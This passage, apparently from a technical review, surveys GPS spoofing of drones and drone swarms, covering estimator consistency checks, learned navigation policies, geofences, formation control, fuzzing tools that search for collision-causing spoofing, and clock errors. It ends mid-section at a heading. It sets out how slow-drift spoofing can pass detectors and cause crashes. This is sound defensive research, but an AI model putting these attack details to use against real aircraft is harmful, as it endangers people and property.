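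The drone dived even though it took its direct height measurements only from the altimeter, not from GPS. The filter still used the vertical velocity from GPS to predict the next height, so a false climb raised the height estimate despite the altimeter's corrections, and the flight controller made the drone descend. A second sensor gives less protection than it seems to if the false signal can still enter the calculation through another variable.

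Precise control was much harder than causing a crash. The spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time, and a safety pilot stood by in case the drone drifted out of control. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) analyses the problem more fully and distinguishes overt spoofing from covert spoofing, which tries to avoid detection by both the receiver and the state estimator. In the paper's field test, the drone developed navigation errors it could not recover from and crashed.

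Shepard and colleagues write that the Hornet Mini was in its as-sold configuration. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the White Sands result as the takeover of "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". The test therefore provides little evidence about drones that can detect spoofing and switch to other sensors.

A more recent simulation gave a similar result with ArduPilot. In *GPS Spoofing on UAV Simulation using Ardupilot*, Li and Song (2025) sent false coordinates to a simulated drone flying in a straight line, and it began to fly in a circle. No neural network was involved. The coordinates went directly into the software without passing through a receiver, and the simulation used a flat map without wind or obstacles. The result shows what an autopilot can do once it accepts false coordinates, but not how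 easily a radio signal could make it accept them.

### A collision despite an accurate camera image

Satellite spoofing cannot alter what a drone's depth camera measures. Each pixel gives the distance to the nearest surface in that direction, so an obstacle ahead appears in the image even when the drone's coordinates are wrong. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) tests whether a false position could still cause a collision.

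Their policy follows a design that they found in many recent navigation systems. The depth image passes through convolutional layers, which reduce it to a smaller set of visual features. Later layers combine these features with the distance and direction to the goal:

distance = |goal − estimated position|

relative direction = bearing from the estimated position to the goal − heading

The network outputs a speed and a change of heading. It was trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates of an action's value, to reduce the risk of overestimating it. A false position changes the computed distance and direction to the goal but not the image.

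In the first experiment, the researchers set no limit on the false position. They looked for coordinates that would make the network steer towards a nearby obstacle, and the simulated drone collided with it. The test is unrealistic because the attacker would have to know the network's internal parameters and the current depth image, and a working consistency check would reject many of the false positions.

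Jung and colleagues then fed false coordinates to PX4 in a separate simulation to find out what a real autopilot might accept. PX4's position estimate moved tens of metres from its true position. Its test ratio, which works like ArduPilot's, stayed below 1, so the filter kept accepting the readings. Jung and colleagues add that spoofing can succeed with the ratio below 0.2.

This result set the limit on false positions in the main experiment. The drone started 100 metres from an obstacle, with its goal 150 metres ahead. In one layout the goal was directly behind the obstacle, and in the other it was 30 metres to one side. Without spoofing, the drone got past the obstacle in both layouts. When spoofing gradually shifted its reported position in small steps, it hit the obstacle in both layouts, although the depth image was unaltered.

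Jung and colleagues attribute the collisions to the way the network processes the goal and the obstacle together. The drone should fly straight on if the goal is in front of the obstacle, but go around the obstacle if the goal is behind it. An error in position can therefore change the network's response to an accurate image.

Suppose the obstacle is 20 metres ahead and the goal 70 metres ahead. If the position estimate is 60 metres too far forward, the goal appears to be 10 metres away, closer than the obstacle. Flying straight on would then be the correct response to the false observation. The two inputs can conflict in this way, but the paper does not establish that this confusion caused either collision.

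The researchers also suggest that distance and direction have a strong influence because they enter the network late, alongside the processed image. This is plausible but untested. The researchers could test it by training networks that combine the inputs at different stages and giving them all the same false positions.

The experiments show that such collisions are possible, but not how often they would happen, because the paper presents only a few simulated flights and no success rate. Its PX4 and policy tests were separate, so no false position passed through the autopilot's filter and on to the network in a single flight. The tests therefore leave out an important interaction. When a drone reacts to a false position, its real motion changes, and so do the motion-sensor readings that the filter uses for its next prediction. The paper's figures for how quickly an attacker can shift PX4's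 estimate also differ tenfold between passages. Finally, the paper assumes that the attacker can measure the drone's true position from outside throughout the flight.

Policies with broadly similar inputs work on real aircraft. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports that a policy using depth images and estimates of the drone's state made 20 flights, covering 589 metres in total, without a collision. But the published outdoor flight path comes from a visual-inertial system, which tracks motion with a camera and motion sensors, so these flights do not test satellite spoofing.

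### From a wrong estimate to a wrong action

Panda's simulation runs the filter, the policy and the flight controller together, so it includes the interaction that Jung and colleagues left out. The simulation has no camera, so the policy receives obstacles only as positions relative to the drone's estimated position. The policy outputs a velocity, which a conventional controller converts into motor commands. Panda first trained the policy network to imitate a conventional obstacle-avoidance program, then improved it by reinforcement learning over 6,000 simulated flights.

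With accurate satellite readings, the drone reached its goal in about 98% of flights. Adding simple errors to the readings reduced the success rate to about 45%. Panda also searched for the most damaging errors that would rarely fail the consistency check. The worst of these reduced success to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from about 2% to 70–72%. How easily a detector can identify an error is a poor guide to how dangerous the error is. The detectors identified errors that swung back and forth almost perfectly, but these did less damage, with success rates of 59% and 67%.

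For small errors, Panda describes the path from reading to action with a product of three terms:

change in action ≈ J × G × K × error in the satellite reading

K is the share of the error that the filter adds to its estimate. G describes how the estimate changes the policy's observation, and J describes how strongly the network's output responds to that change. Panda tested the last step by shifting the estimates by up to 40 centimetres in position and 0.4 metres per second in velocity, without moving the simulated drone. The approximation was accurate for small shifts and became less so as they grew.

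Panda also proves that, if the change in action has a first-order effect on the expected reward, some small error will pass the consistency check and make the flight worse on average. The proof would work equally well for a smooth hand-written controller. It doesn't apply where the policy already takes the best possible action, since a small change near a maximum barely reduces the reward. The harm that the theorem guarantees could be tiny, so the evidence for serious harm comes from the simulations.

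False readings in those simulations also corrupt the velocity estimate that the conventional controller uses to carry out the network's commands, so the network is not solely responsible for the collisions. Panda did not run a conventional planner with the same errors, so it is unclear how much of the loss another design would have avoided.

### Which failures are specific to learned policies?

Any controller that flies to a set of coordinates will go to the wrong place if its position estimate is wrong. Even a perfect planner would stop 40 metres from its goal if the estimate were 40 metres off, and it would misplace mapped obstacles by the same distance relative to the drone. The 2012 tests and Li and Song's simulation are examples of this failure.

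Ignoring uncertainty is common in conventional control as well as in neural networks. Engelsman and Klein point out that conventional flight controllers usually treat the estimated state as the true one. When the estimate drifts, they respond as though the drone had really moved, sometimes aggressively. Engelsman and Klein modified six types of controller to respond less strongly in directions where the estimator is uncertain. With one of them, at 10 metres per second, the change reduced path-following error by 24% and estimation error by 33%.

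A learned policy could also take the estimator's uncertainty as an input, but this would help mainly under jamming. In a standard Kalman filter, the calculated uncertainty depends on the assumed accuracy of the readings, not on their values. The uncertainty can therefore stay as low as in normal flight during a slow drift that passes the check.

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem more specific to learned policies. A hand-written rule that flies towards the goal at a limited speed does the same thing whether the goal is 100 metres or 10 kilometres away. A network trained only on goals within 200 metres may respond to a goal 10 kilometres away in a way nobody has examined. But slow drift in the reported position can cause failures even when every input is familiar.

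The collision in Jung and colleagues' experiment has more to do with learning, because the network had to learn from experience how to balance reaching the goal against avoiding obstacles, and nothing outside the network prevented it from flying into a nearby surface. But some conventional methods also combine these two aims. A potential-field planner adds an attraction towards the goal to a repulsion from each obstacle, so a false goal position can change that balance too. The weakness therefore comes partly from combining the two aims in a single calculation, whether engineers write it or a network learns it.

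A policy that doesn't use position avoids the problem. *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing* (2022) compared two learned policies on simulated race tracks. One received the drone's exact position and motion and completed every flight on all three tracks, but its success rate collapsed when position drift was added. The other flew by camera and was unaffected. Since both policies were learned, the difference came from their inputs. But a racing drone only has to find the next gate, whereas a delivery drone usually needs coordinates to reach a destination that is not yet in view.

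### Geofences and return points

A geofence is a boundary that a drone's software is supposed to keep it from crossing, and a return point is the place it flies back to, for example after losing its radio link. The software usually stores both as coordinates and compares them with the drone's estimated position. If that estimate is false, the drone can cross the geofence or return to the wrong place without the software detecting an error.

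Suppose a drone's estimated position is 30 metres inside its geofence, but its true position is 45 metres further out. The drone is then 15 metres outside the fence, and no alarm sounds because the estimated position is still inside. If the false position is instead outside the fence, the software may make the drone stop or land while it is in a permitted area.

Whether a drone returns to its starting point depends on when the position error begins and ends. If the drone recorded its home accurately and spoofing started later, it will come back to the wrong place. If the same error was present at take-off and on return, the errors cancel out and the drone lands where it started. But if the error was present at take-off and has disappeared by the time the drone returns, it will navigate accurately to a false home position.

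An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran used a false position to capture an American surveillance drone in December 2011. According to this account, Iran jammed the drone's control link so that it flew home automatically, then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested the drone might have been programmed to fall back on civilian signals if it lost the military ones.

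Westbrook (2023) warns that managers who use geofences as their only protection against hostile drones need to account for intrusion by spoofing. Spoofing can also defeat geofences that designers add because they cannot predict everything a learned policy might do. If the policy and the fence use the same position estimate, one error can both misdirect the drone and keep the fence from stopping it.

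### Would a separate obstacle-avoidance layer do better?

A conventional planner with its own obstacle-avoidance layer should, in principle, handle Jung and colleagues' scenario better. A false position could still send the drone towards the wrong place, but the avoidance layer could use the depth camera to measure the distance to the obstacle and stop the drone before a collision. This protection can fail if the planner uses the satellite-corrected position to combine successive images into a map, because a jump in that position can put the same wall in two places.

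No published test appears to give learned and conventional navigation systems the same spoofed satellite positions. Most available comparisons, including the two below, address other difficulties. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) found that a learned policy outperformed traditional systems at high speed in complex surroundings. Traditional systems perform sensing, mapping and planning one after another, which adds delay and lets errors accumulate. *PILOT* (2026) reports that its learned policy succeeded more often and kept farther from obstacles than EGO-Planner, a conventional planner, but that EGO-Planner produced more efficient paths and used computing power more efficiently.

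The closest experiment is in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026). Zongo and Wei simulated about 65 delivery drones per run on crossing and merging routes. Each drone had a learned policy that could slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. The simulated interference shifted reported positions by up to 60 metres on each axis and speeds by up to 2 metres per second, always in the direction that hid danger. Two drones passing within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision.

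Zongo and Wei compared two safeguards. Both began by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation that was consistent with the reported positions and an assumed maximum error. An action filter then checked the policy's chosen action against a hand-written safety score:

h = d² − 100² + α(r · v)

Here d is the distance between two drones in metres, and r · v, the dot product of their relative position and relative velocity, is negative when they are approaching each other. α sets how much the approach speed matters. If an action would have made h fall by more than 20% in the next second, the filter replaced it with the nearest acceptable one. An observation filter instead left the action unchanged and gave the policy the dangerous situation as its input.

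The action filter made almost no difference, but the observation filter cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. At the setting that achieved this, the observation filter could make two drones appear up to 84 metres closer along each axis than their reported positions indicated. Zongo and Wei attribute the action filter's poor result to its hand-written rule, which looked only one second ahead and could interrupt a manoeuvre that was already working, because the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps.

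Correcting the observation also had drawbacks. It raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when positions were accurate, and it worked well only when the assumed maximum error was about right. Zongo and Wei also note that the action filter can offer a formal safety guarantee, which regulators might require, whereas the observation filter depends on the policy responding appropriately. The guarantee holds only if the assumed maximum error is large enough.

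These results are a reason to doubt hand-written rules that rely on the same false positions as the policy, at least when engineers add them after training. They are much weaker evidence against a complete conventional planner, because the rule in this experiment could only adjust speed and had no sensor of its own. A layer with a depth camera could measure the distance to a wall without knowing the drone's coordinates, so it could prevent the collision even if the drone never found its goal.

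## How does one drone's false position or time affect the rest of the group?

When spoofing gives one drone a false position, the drone sends that position to its neighbours by radio and they steer by it, even though their own satellite receivers are working normally. In simulations, this has made drones with accurate coordinates crash into obstacles and each other. False time can make a neighbour's accurate position look older or newer than it is, make radio messages overlap, and ruin some measurements of the distance between drones.

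### Measure, share, compare, steer

In a group without a central controller, each drone repeatedly measures its position and velocity, shares them by radio, compares them with its neighbours' and then steers. The steering command depends on the differences between these measurements and on the mission's goals (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026, *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*).

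An error in one drone's measured position affects the group when the drones compare positions. Suppose drone B is 20 metres east of drone A, but A's reported position is 10 metres too far east. Both drones then calculate that they are 10 metres apart. Because their results agree, they cannot discover the error unless they also measure the distance directly, for example by radio.

Drone A tends to react more strongly than its neighbours because it places all of them 10 metres too far west, while each of them misplaces only A.

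### Five drones in formation

A simple formation rule shows how the group divides the error. Each of five drones has an assigned place, every drone receives every other drone's position, and each sets its velocity by

uᵢ = k × Σⱼ [(zⱼ − dⱼ) − (zᵢ − dᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the reported position of drone i, dᵢ is its assigned place, and k is the gain, which sets how quickly the drones respond. The term zᵢ − dᵢ is the drone's apparent displacement from its place. Each drone moves until its apparent displacement matches that of the others.

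Suppose the drones start in their proper places and drone 1 acquires a constant error of 10 metres to the east. The other four seem to be lagging behind it, so they fly east, while drone 1 flies west. They stop when all five have the same apparent displacement, s. By then drone 1 is really s − 10 metres from its place and each of the others is s metres from theirs. The average true position of the group does not change, because any two drones move towards each other at equal rates. The true displacements therefore add up to zero:

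(s − 10) + 4s = 0, so s = 2

Drone 1 settles 8 metres west of its place and the other four settle 2 metres east of theirs. With a gain of 0.1 per second, most of this happens within five seconds:

| Time (s) | True displacement of drone 1 (m east) | True displacement of the other four (m east) | Apparent displacement of drone 1 (m east) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −3.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
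| 2 | −5.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 5 | −7.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | −7.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

In a group of N drones, each accurate drone moves by 1/N of the error. With 20 drones and a 10-metre error, each accurate drone moves half a metre and the spoofed drone moves 9.5 metres. A larger group reduces the effect on each accurate drone, but the gap between the spoofed drone and the others is still wrong by the full 10 metres, which is enough for a collision if the drones are supposed to fly 8 metres apart. Removing some of the radio links slows the process but doesn't change the result, provided that the remaining links connect the whole group and work equally in both directions.

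The result changes if each drone also steers towards its own satellite waypoint. The four accurate drones are still drawn east at first but then steer back to their places, while the spoofed drone ends up the full 10 metres out of position. The accurate drones' displacement is temporary, so it matters mainly if something is in their path at the time.

### When every drone is spoofed

If all five drones report positions 10 metres too far east, the error cancels out of every difference between their positions, and the formation rule makes no correction. The drones also use their reported positions to fly to waypoints, so the whole formation keeps its shape but arrives 10 metres west of its destination.

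Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated spoofing against eight drones running ArduPilot software. Adding the same slowly growing false displacement to all eight drones' positions took them about 10.1 metres off course. None of the autopilots' built-in alarms went off in any of the 20 runs. Measuring the distances between the drones did not reveal the spoofing either, because those distances had not changed.

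In practice, spoofing does not give every drone exactly the same position error. Park and Yoo (2026) explain in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* that if a single transmitter spoofs a whole group, every drone computes nearly the same position, so the reported formation collapses to a point while the real drones are still spread out. A more elaborate attack can preserve the formation, but only approximately.

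Under the five-drone rule, this collapse would drive the real formation apart. Each drone would appear to be in the same place as its neighbours and would fly outwards to restore the spacing. But moving would not change its computed position. Because all the false signals come from one place, the movement changes every pseudorange by the same amount, and the receiver treats that change as clock error. With the gain used above, a drone assigned a place 10 metres from the centre of the formation would fly outwards at 5 metres per second for as long as the spoofing lasted.

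### Crashes of drones that nobody spoofed

The formation rule does not include obstacles. Yao and colleagues added them and looked for cases in which giving one drone a position that is wrong by 5 or 10 metres makes a different drone crash.

The tests used two well-known control algorithms, both written by hand. The Vicsek algorithm, published in 2018, makes neighbouring drones match their velocities so that they travel as a flock, and its developers flew it on 30 real drones. The Olfati-Saber algorithm, from 2002, uses imaginary forces that pull drones together when they are too far apart and push them away from each other and from obstacles. Both have to balance reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the group together.

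A false position can upset this balance. Suppose an obstacle pushes a drone to the right at 2 metres per second, while its neighbours pull it to the left at 1 metre per second. The drone moves right and gets past. If a neighbour falsely reports a position further to the left and the pull doubles, the two cancel out and the drone flies straight at the obstacle. An even stronger pull would take it safely past on the left. The drone crashes only if the disturbance is neither too weak nor too strong, so a disturbance that causes a crash is hard to find by trial and error.

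Yao and colleagues wrote two tools that search for such cases by fuzzing, a testing method in which software tries many inputs until one causes a failure. SwarmFuzzGraph, which the team introduced in an earlier conference paper, first simulates a mission without spoofing. It uses the results to build a graph of how strongly each drone influences the others, then ranks the drones with PageRank, a method for finding the most influential points in a network. It pairs an influential drone with one that passes close to the obstacle, then adjusts the timing of the first drone's false position step by step to bring the second drone closer to the obstacle.

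SwarmFuzzBinary works without the graph. It simulates each pair of drones twice, once with no spoofing and once with the maximum spoofing. If the second drone passes the obstacle on the left in one simulation and on the right in the other, some intermediate amount of spoofing should produce a collision. The tool tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range in which the drone changes sides, and repeats.

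The table gives the share of missions in which each tool found a failure, with 100 missions for each combination.

| Drones in group | False displacement | SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
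| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

SwarmFuzzGraph found no failures with the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but SwarmFuzzBinary found failures in most of the same missions. The first result therefore reflects a weakness of SwarmFuzzGraph rather than a strength of the algorithm.

The percentages are the share of missions in which a deliberate search found at least one failure, either a crash or a drone that stopped making progress. They don't measure how likely a spoofed group is to crash. For five drones using the Vicsek algorithm with a 10-metre error, SwarmFuzzGraph found failures in 49% of missions, while choosing the drones and timing at random found them in 8%. Accidental interference is presumably closer to the random case.

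The averages also don't show that the Olfati-Saber algorithm is less safe, because its missions had 14 obstacles in a square 300 metres across, while the Vicsek missions had one obstacle on a route of about 230 metres. The crashes also differed. Under the Vicsek algorithm, a drone hit the obstacle because keeping the group together took priority over avoiding it. In the Olfati-Saber missions, drones with accurate positions hit each other. In one case, a drone was drawn towards an obstacle and stopped, hemmed in by its neighbours, and another drone hit the stopped drone.

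Larger groups failed more often in Yao and colleagues' experiment, although in the formation example a larger group dilutes the error. Yao and colleagues explain that their larger groups were denser, which left less room to manoeuvre. All groups started within the same 50-metre range, so the experiment does not show what happens if a group grows and keeps its spacing.

The simulation makes crashes easier to produce than they would be in the field. Both algorithms avoided collisions using GPS positions alone, so a drone with a depth camera might have stopped in time. The researchers added the false displacement directly to the GPS reading, but a state estimator might reject it. The filter in the earlier example, with its 6.7-metre limit, would accept a sudden 5-metre jump but at first reject one of 10 metres. The simulation also had no wind.

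The experiment also assumes that the false signal reaches only one drone. Yao and colleagues consider this feasible if the drones are at least two metres apart, but Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that singling out one member of a group may be beyond current technology. Even without such targeting, one drone could have a false position because it is the first to enter a spoofed area, has a cheaper receiver than the others, or picks up reflections from a building.

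### Drones that divide up an area

The effects of a false position can also outlast it. Ranganathan and colleagues showed this with drones that spread out to watch an area. Each drone is responsible for every point closer to it than to any other drone, a region called its Voronoi cell. It flies to the centre of its cell and reports its new position, and all the drones redraw their cells. They repeat this procedure, known as Lloyd's algorithm, until their cells are nearly equal in size.

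One false position report can send two drones to the wrong places. Drones A and B divide a strip 100 metres long, with the boundary halfway between their reported positions. A is at 25 metres and B is at 75, so the boundary is at 50 and each drone is in the middle of its half. A's receiver then reports 65 metres for a single round, so both drones put the boundary at 70. B flies to the middle of its smaller section, at 85. A's software calculates that A has to move from 65 to 35, the middle of its larger section, so A flies back 30 metres from its true position at 25 and ends up 5 metres outside the strip.

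When the false signal stops, the drones are at −5 and 85 metres. They move to 20 and 70 in the next round, then to 22.5 and 72.5, gradually approaching their original places. On this strip they always return to the same arrangement. In two dimensions, several arrangements can put every drone at the centre of its cell, so a larger group may settle into a different arrangement from the one it started in.

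Ranganathan and colleagues spoofed one drone at a time for one, two or three rounds, starting from ten random layouts with 75 runs for each. In some layouts, one round of spoofing more than tripled the number of rounds the group needed to settle. In others, the group settled faster than normal, though not necessarily in a useful arrangement. The drones usually flew farther in total, and in the worst cases about five times the normal distance, which would drain their batteries. When the false position was close to the true one, the distance at most doubled.

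They also show a case in which the drones ended up with different areas after spoofing. An attacker might use this to create a gap in surveillance, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could produce a particular gap. Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas state in *Breaking the Formation*, a magazine version of the study, that they did not consider jamming and that the drones had no advanced defences against spoofing. If jamming left one drone without a position to send, the others might divide its area among themselves or keep using its last report.

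### Drone shows that lost satellite navigation

In the best-known failure of a large group of drones, 46 of the 100 drones in a light show fell over Victoria Harbour in Hong Kong in October 2018. Officials attributed the failure to jamming, and errors probably did not spread from one drone to another. South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* reports the tourism board's estimate of at least HK$1 million (US$127,500) in damage.

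Accounts differ on why the drones fell. The board's executive director said the drones were designed to fly back to their take-off point, but that the interfering signals were so strong that many dropped. The founder of a local drone association said they landed on the water when they detected an interruption. If the founder's account is right, the software may have worked as designed, but with a safety response unsuited to a harbour.

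In a choreographed show, each drone can follow its own stored path without reacting to its neighbours' reported positions. Many can still fail at once if they all lose the same signals. CGTN's *Why Ehang's record-breaking 1,374-drone show became a disaster?* quotes Ehang, the Chinese company behind the show, as saying that jamming left 496 drones without a position. Ehang had an interest in blaming outside interference, and its letter about the failure did not identify the source.

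### What carries over to learned policies?

A position error changes the inputs to a learned policy just as it changes those to a hand-written controller. If the inputs include each neighbour's reported position minus the drone's own, a 10-metre error in one position changes the difference by 10 metres. If every drone has the same error, the differences do not change, and a policy that receives nothing else will behave exactly as it would with accurate positions.

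The split of 8 metres and 2 metres follows from a rule in which speed is proportional to distance and every drone has the same gain, so a trained network may respond differently to the same error. It might not react when a neighbour appears to be 60 metres away instead of 50, but swerve hard when one appears to be 5 metres away instead of 15, because training penalises close approaches.

Crashes like those Yao and colleagues found are plausible with learned policies, which also have to balance the destination, the obstacles and the group. Zongo and Wei's simulation gives some support for this, since its delivery drones had more near-collisions when the reported positions were false. But the success rates for the Vicsek and Olfati-Saber algorithms are little guide to how often a learned policy would fail, and it is a guess that larger learned groups would be more vulnerable.

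Developers could probably use SwarmFuzzBinary on a learned policy, because it only needs to run the controller and record which side of an obstacle a drone passes. Yao and colleagues expect it to work on other decentralised algorithms, though their examples are also hand-written. The method assumes that the drone's path shifts smoothly as the spoofing increases. A learned policy might switch abruptly from one side to the other, and there may then be no level of spoofing in between that causes a collision.

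Some drones that learn to coordinate don't exchange coordinates. Their networks develop their own messages during training, and the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these messages are often hard to interpret. A false position could still influence such a message, but engineers would have no reported coordinate to inspect. Any estimate of how far the error would spread would be a guess.

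### What groups use satellite time for

Drones in a group may use satellite time to take turns on a radio channel, timestamp their messages, and measure how far apart they are by timing how long a radio signal takes to arrive.

The effect of a clock error depends mainly on what the clock is used for. The table compares an error of 1 millisecond, about what Baweja found in the spoofed receiver in Norway, with an error of half a second. In each case, only one drone's clock is wrong.

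| Use of time | 1 millisecond error | 0.5 second error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the position of a neighbour flying at 20 m/s | 2 cm | 10 m |
| Taking turns in 5-millisecond radio slots | Message runs into the next slot | Message may fall in any drone's slot |
| Distance from a one-way radio signal | 300 km | 150,000 km |
| Distance from a two-way radio exchange | No effect | No effect |

When two messages overlap, the receiving drones may lose both, so one drone with a wrong clock can also block messages from a neighbour whose clock is right. Designers leave short gaps between slots to allow for small timing errors, but these gaps reduce the time available for transmission.

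In one-way ranging, the receiving drone calculates distance by subtracting the sending time from the arrival time and multiplying by the speed of light. Software can easily discard a result as implausible as 300 kilometres. A clock error of 100 nanoseconds may be more dangerous because it changes the calculated distance by only 30 metres, which is plausible.

If every clock in the group is wrong by the same amount, the drones' slots, message ages and distances are still correct. Problems start when the drones communicate with something outside the group that uses the true time, such as a ground station.

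### How half a second becomes 10 metres

A drone that receives a neighbour's position usually has to allow for the neighbour's movement since the message was sent. If the neighbour keeps a steady velocity v, the calculation is

current position = reported position + v × (time now − timestamp)

Suppose a neighbour flying east at 20 metres per second sends an accurate position and timestamp, and the message arrives 0.1 seconds later. The neighbour has moved 2 metres. If the receiving drone's clock is half a second fast, the message appears to be 0.6 seconds old, and the calculation moves the neighbour 12 metres instead of 2. The result is 10 metres too far east:

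error = speed × clock error = 20 m/s × 0.5 s = 10 m

Every position in this example came from accurate satellite readings, so a check of the coordinates would find nothing wrong. The error follows each neighbour's velocity, so it points in a different direction for each one and disappears for one that is hovering. If a sender's clock is fast instead, its message appears to come from the future, and the receiving software may place the sender too far back or reject the message.

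Software that ignores old messages can fail more completely. If it discards anything more than 0.3 seconds old, a drone whose clock is half a second fast will discard every message and fly as if its neighbours had disappeared. A policy that uses the latest position received, without checking the timestamp, is unaffected by a false clock, though it is still subject to the ordinary message delay.

Clock errors can also be far larger. Reuters' *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024) reports that, according to Ken Munro, founder of the cybersecurity firm Pen Test Partners, an airliner's clocks suddenly went forward by years during spoofing. The aircraft lost access to its encrypted communications, and engineers needed weeks to reset its systems. Munro did not name the airline. Drones could be vulnerable in the same way if their radio encryption depends on the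 date. If a group lost its shared radio link, every drone would stop receiving its neighbours' positions at once.

### Which designs have independent clocks?

Every flight computer has an oscillator that keeps time without satellites. If the drones synchronise their clocks before take-off and don't adjust them in flight, spoofing during the flight cannot change them. A cheap crystal that runs fast by ten parts in a million gains 36 milliseconds in an hour. For a neighbour flying at 20 metres per second, that causes a position error of about 70 centimetres, which is usually small enough for the clock to be used for timestamps.

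The oscillator in the satellite receiver that Baweja studied drifts far too much for one-way ranging once the receiver loses its satellites. He estimates that it would add a timing error of about 3 nanoseconds in the first second, equivalent to a little under 1 metre, and about 350 nanoseconds in a minute, equivalent to about 100 metres.

Many local clocks are less independent than they seem because satellite time continually corrects them. Baweja argues that if spoofing shifts satellite time slowly enough, the local clock can follow it and the two will continue to agree. The local clock becomes a separate reference only when the corrections stop, and by then it may already be wrong.

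Two-way ranging avoids the need for a common time. Drone A sends a signal, drone B replies after a delay that it measures and reports, and A measures the whole round trip on its own clock:

distance = c × (round-trip time − reply delay) / 2

Each quantity is an interval measured on one clock, so a constant clock error cancels out. Only a difference in the clocks' rates matters. If B waits 1 millisecond before replying and its clock runs ten parts in a million fast, the measured distance is wrong by 1.5 metres.

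The same kind of exchange can synchronise the drones' clocks by radio. A records when it sends a message (t₁) and receives the reply (t₄), while B records when it receives the message (t₂) and sends the reply (t₃). If the signal takes equally long in both directions, B's clock is ahead of A's by

[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

Two drones can estimate the offset between their clocks by exchanging radio messages, usually on the assumption that the delay is the same in both directions. If the outward message takes 4 milliseconds and the reply takes 2, the estimate is wrong by 1 millisecond. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a system for vehicles that combines such exchanges with a Kalman filter, which tracks both the offset between two clocks and the difference in their rates, to reduce the errors from unequal delays. Synchronising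 by radio makes the group agree on a time, but that time may be wrong. If a spoofed drone provides the reference, all the others adopt its error.

*Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (Lei, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets vehicles combine their views of the surroundings without shared clocks. The receiving vehicle compares the pattern of objects in a neighbour's message with the patterns it saw at several recent moments. The best match shows both when the neighbour observed the scene and where it was relative to the receiver. The paper reports detection results comparable to those of systems with accurate positions and clocks. The method needs both vehicles to see several of the same objects and discards the message if it finds no match, so it would be less useful to drones high over open country or spread far apart.

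### Stale messages in learned coordination

There appear to be no experiments that feed spoofed time to a learned coordination policy. The closest evidence comes from studies of delayed messages, which are also fairly few. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes delays and other communication faults as important but less studied.

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, compare how agents perform when a message arrives late, on time or not at all. They derive a limit on how much reward agents can lose to delay, which depends on how much information the delay keeps from them. They also trained agents to choose whom to communicate with and to send messages that anticipate the future. In simulated navigation and combat games, these agents performed better on average than other communicating agents across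 a range of random delays.

*Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) tested policies that had learned to coordinate without delays and found that performance fell quickly as delays grew. The worst result was for a simulated two-legged walker whose parts are controlled by separate agents. Its policy collapsed under even the shortest delay. Performance fell less on tasks where small errors are easier to correct. None of the tasks involved drones, and a widely spaced drone formation may tolerate delay better than a walker that has to balance.

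Mednikov and Gal then added software, without retraining the policy, that predicts each neighbour's present state from its last message. A neural network predicts how the neighbour will move, and a Kalman filter corrects the prediction when a new message arrives. This restored much of the lost performance. A simpler predictor that assumed roughly steady motion did about as well in one easy task but failed on the walker and a simulated robot arm. Predictions were least accurate in two tasks where the agents moved about freely, because a neighbour's next decision is hard to predict from its past movement.

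The correction uses timestamps to decide how far ahead to predict a neighbour's position. If a clock is half a second fast, the correction would predict half a second too far and give the policy a confident estimate of a place the neighbour has not yet reached. Without the correction, the policy would use the last reported position whatever the timestamp. Software that protects a group against late messages could therefore make the group more vulnerable to false time.

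## Can training on false positions protect a policy?

Training on false positions can make a policy less likely to fly dangerously when its position is wrong, but it cannot supply the true position. In simulation, such training has let delivery drones tolerate more false observations before near-collisions begin. It has also helped a single drone reach its goal under a kind of spoofing not used in its training. The evidence is weaker for slow-drift spoofing, because most of this training uses errors that come and go at random.

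However long it lasts, training on false positions can't teach a policy to distinguish two situations that give it identical inputs. Suppose a drone is 40 metres north of its landing pad, but spoofing makes every input the policy uses the same as it would be directly above the pad. The policy has to respond in the same way in both places. Training can only find a response that is tolerable in both, or teach the policy to use another input that differs between them, such as a camera image.

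### Delivery drones that share false positions

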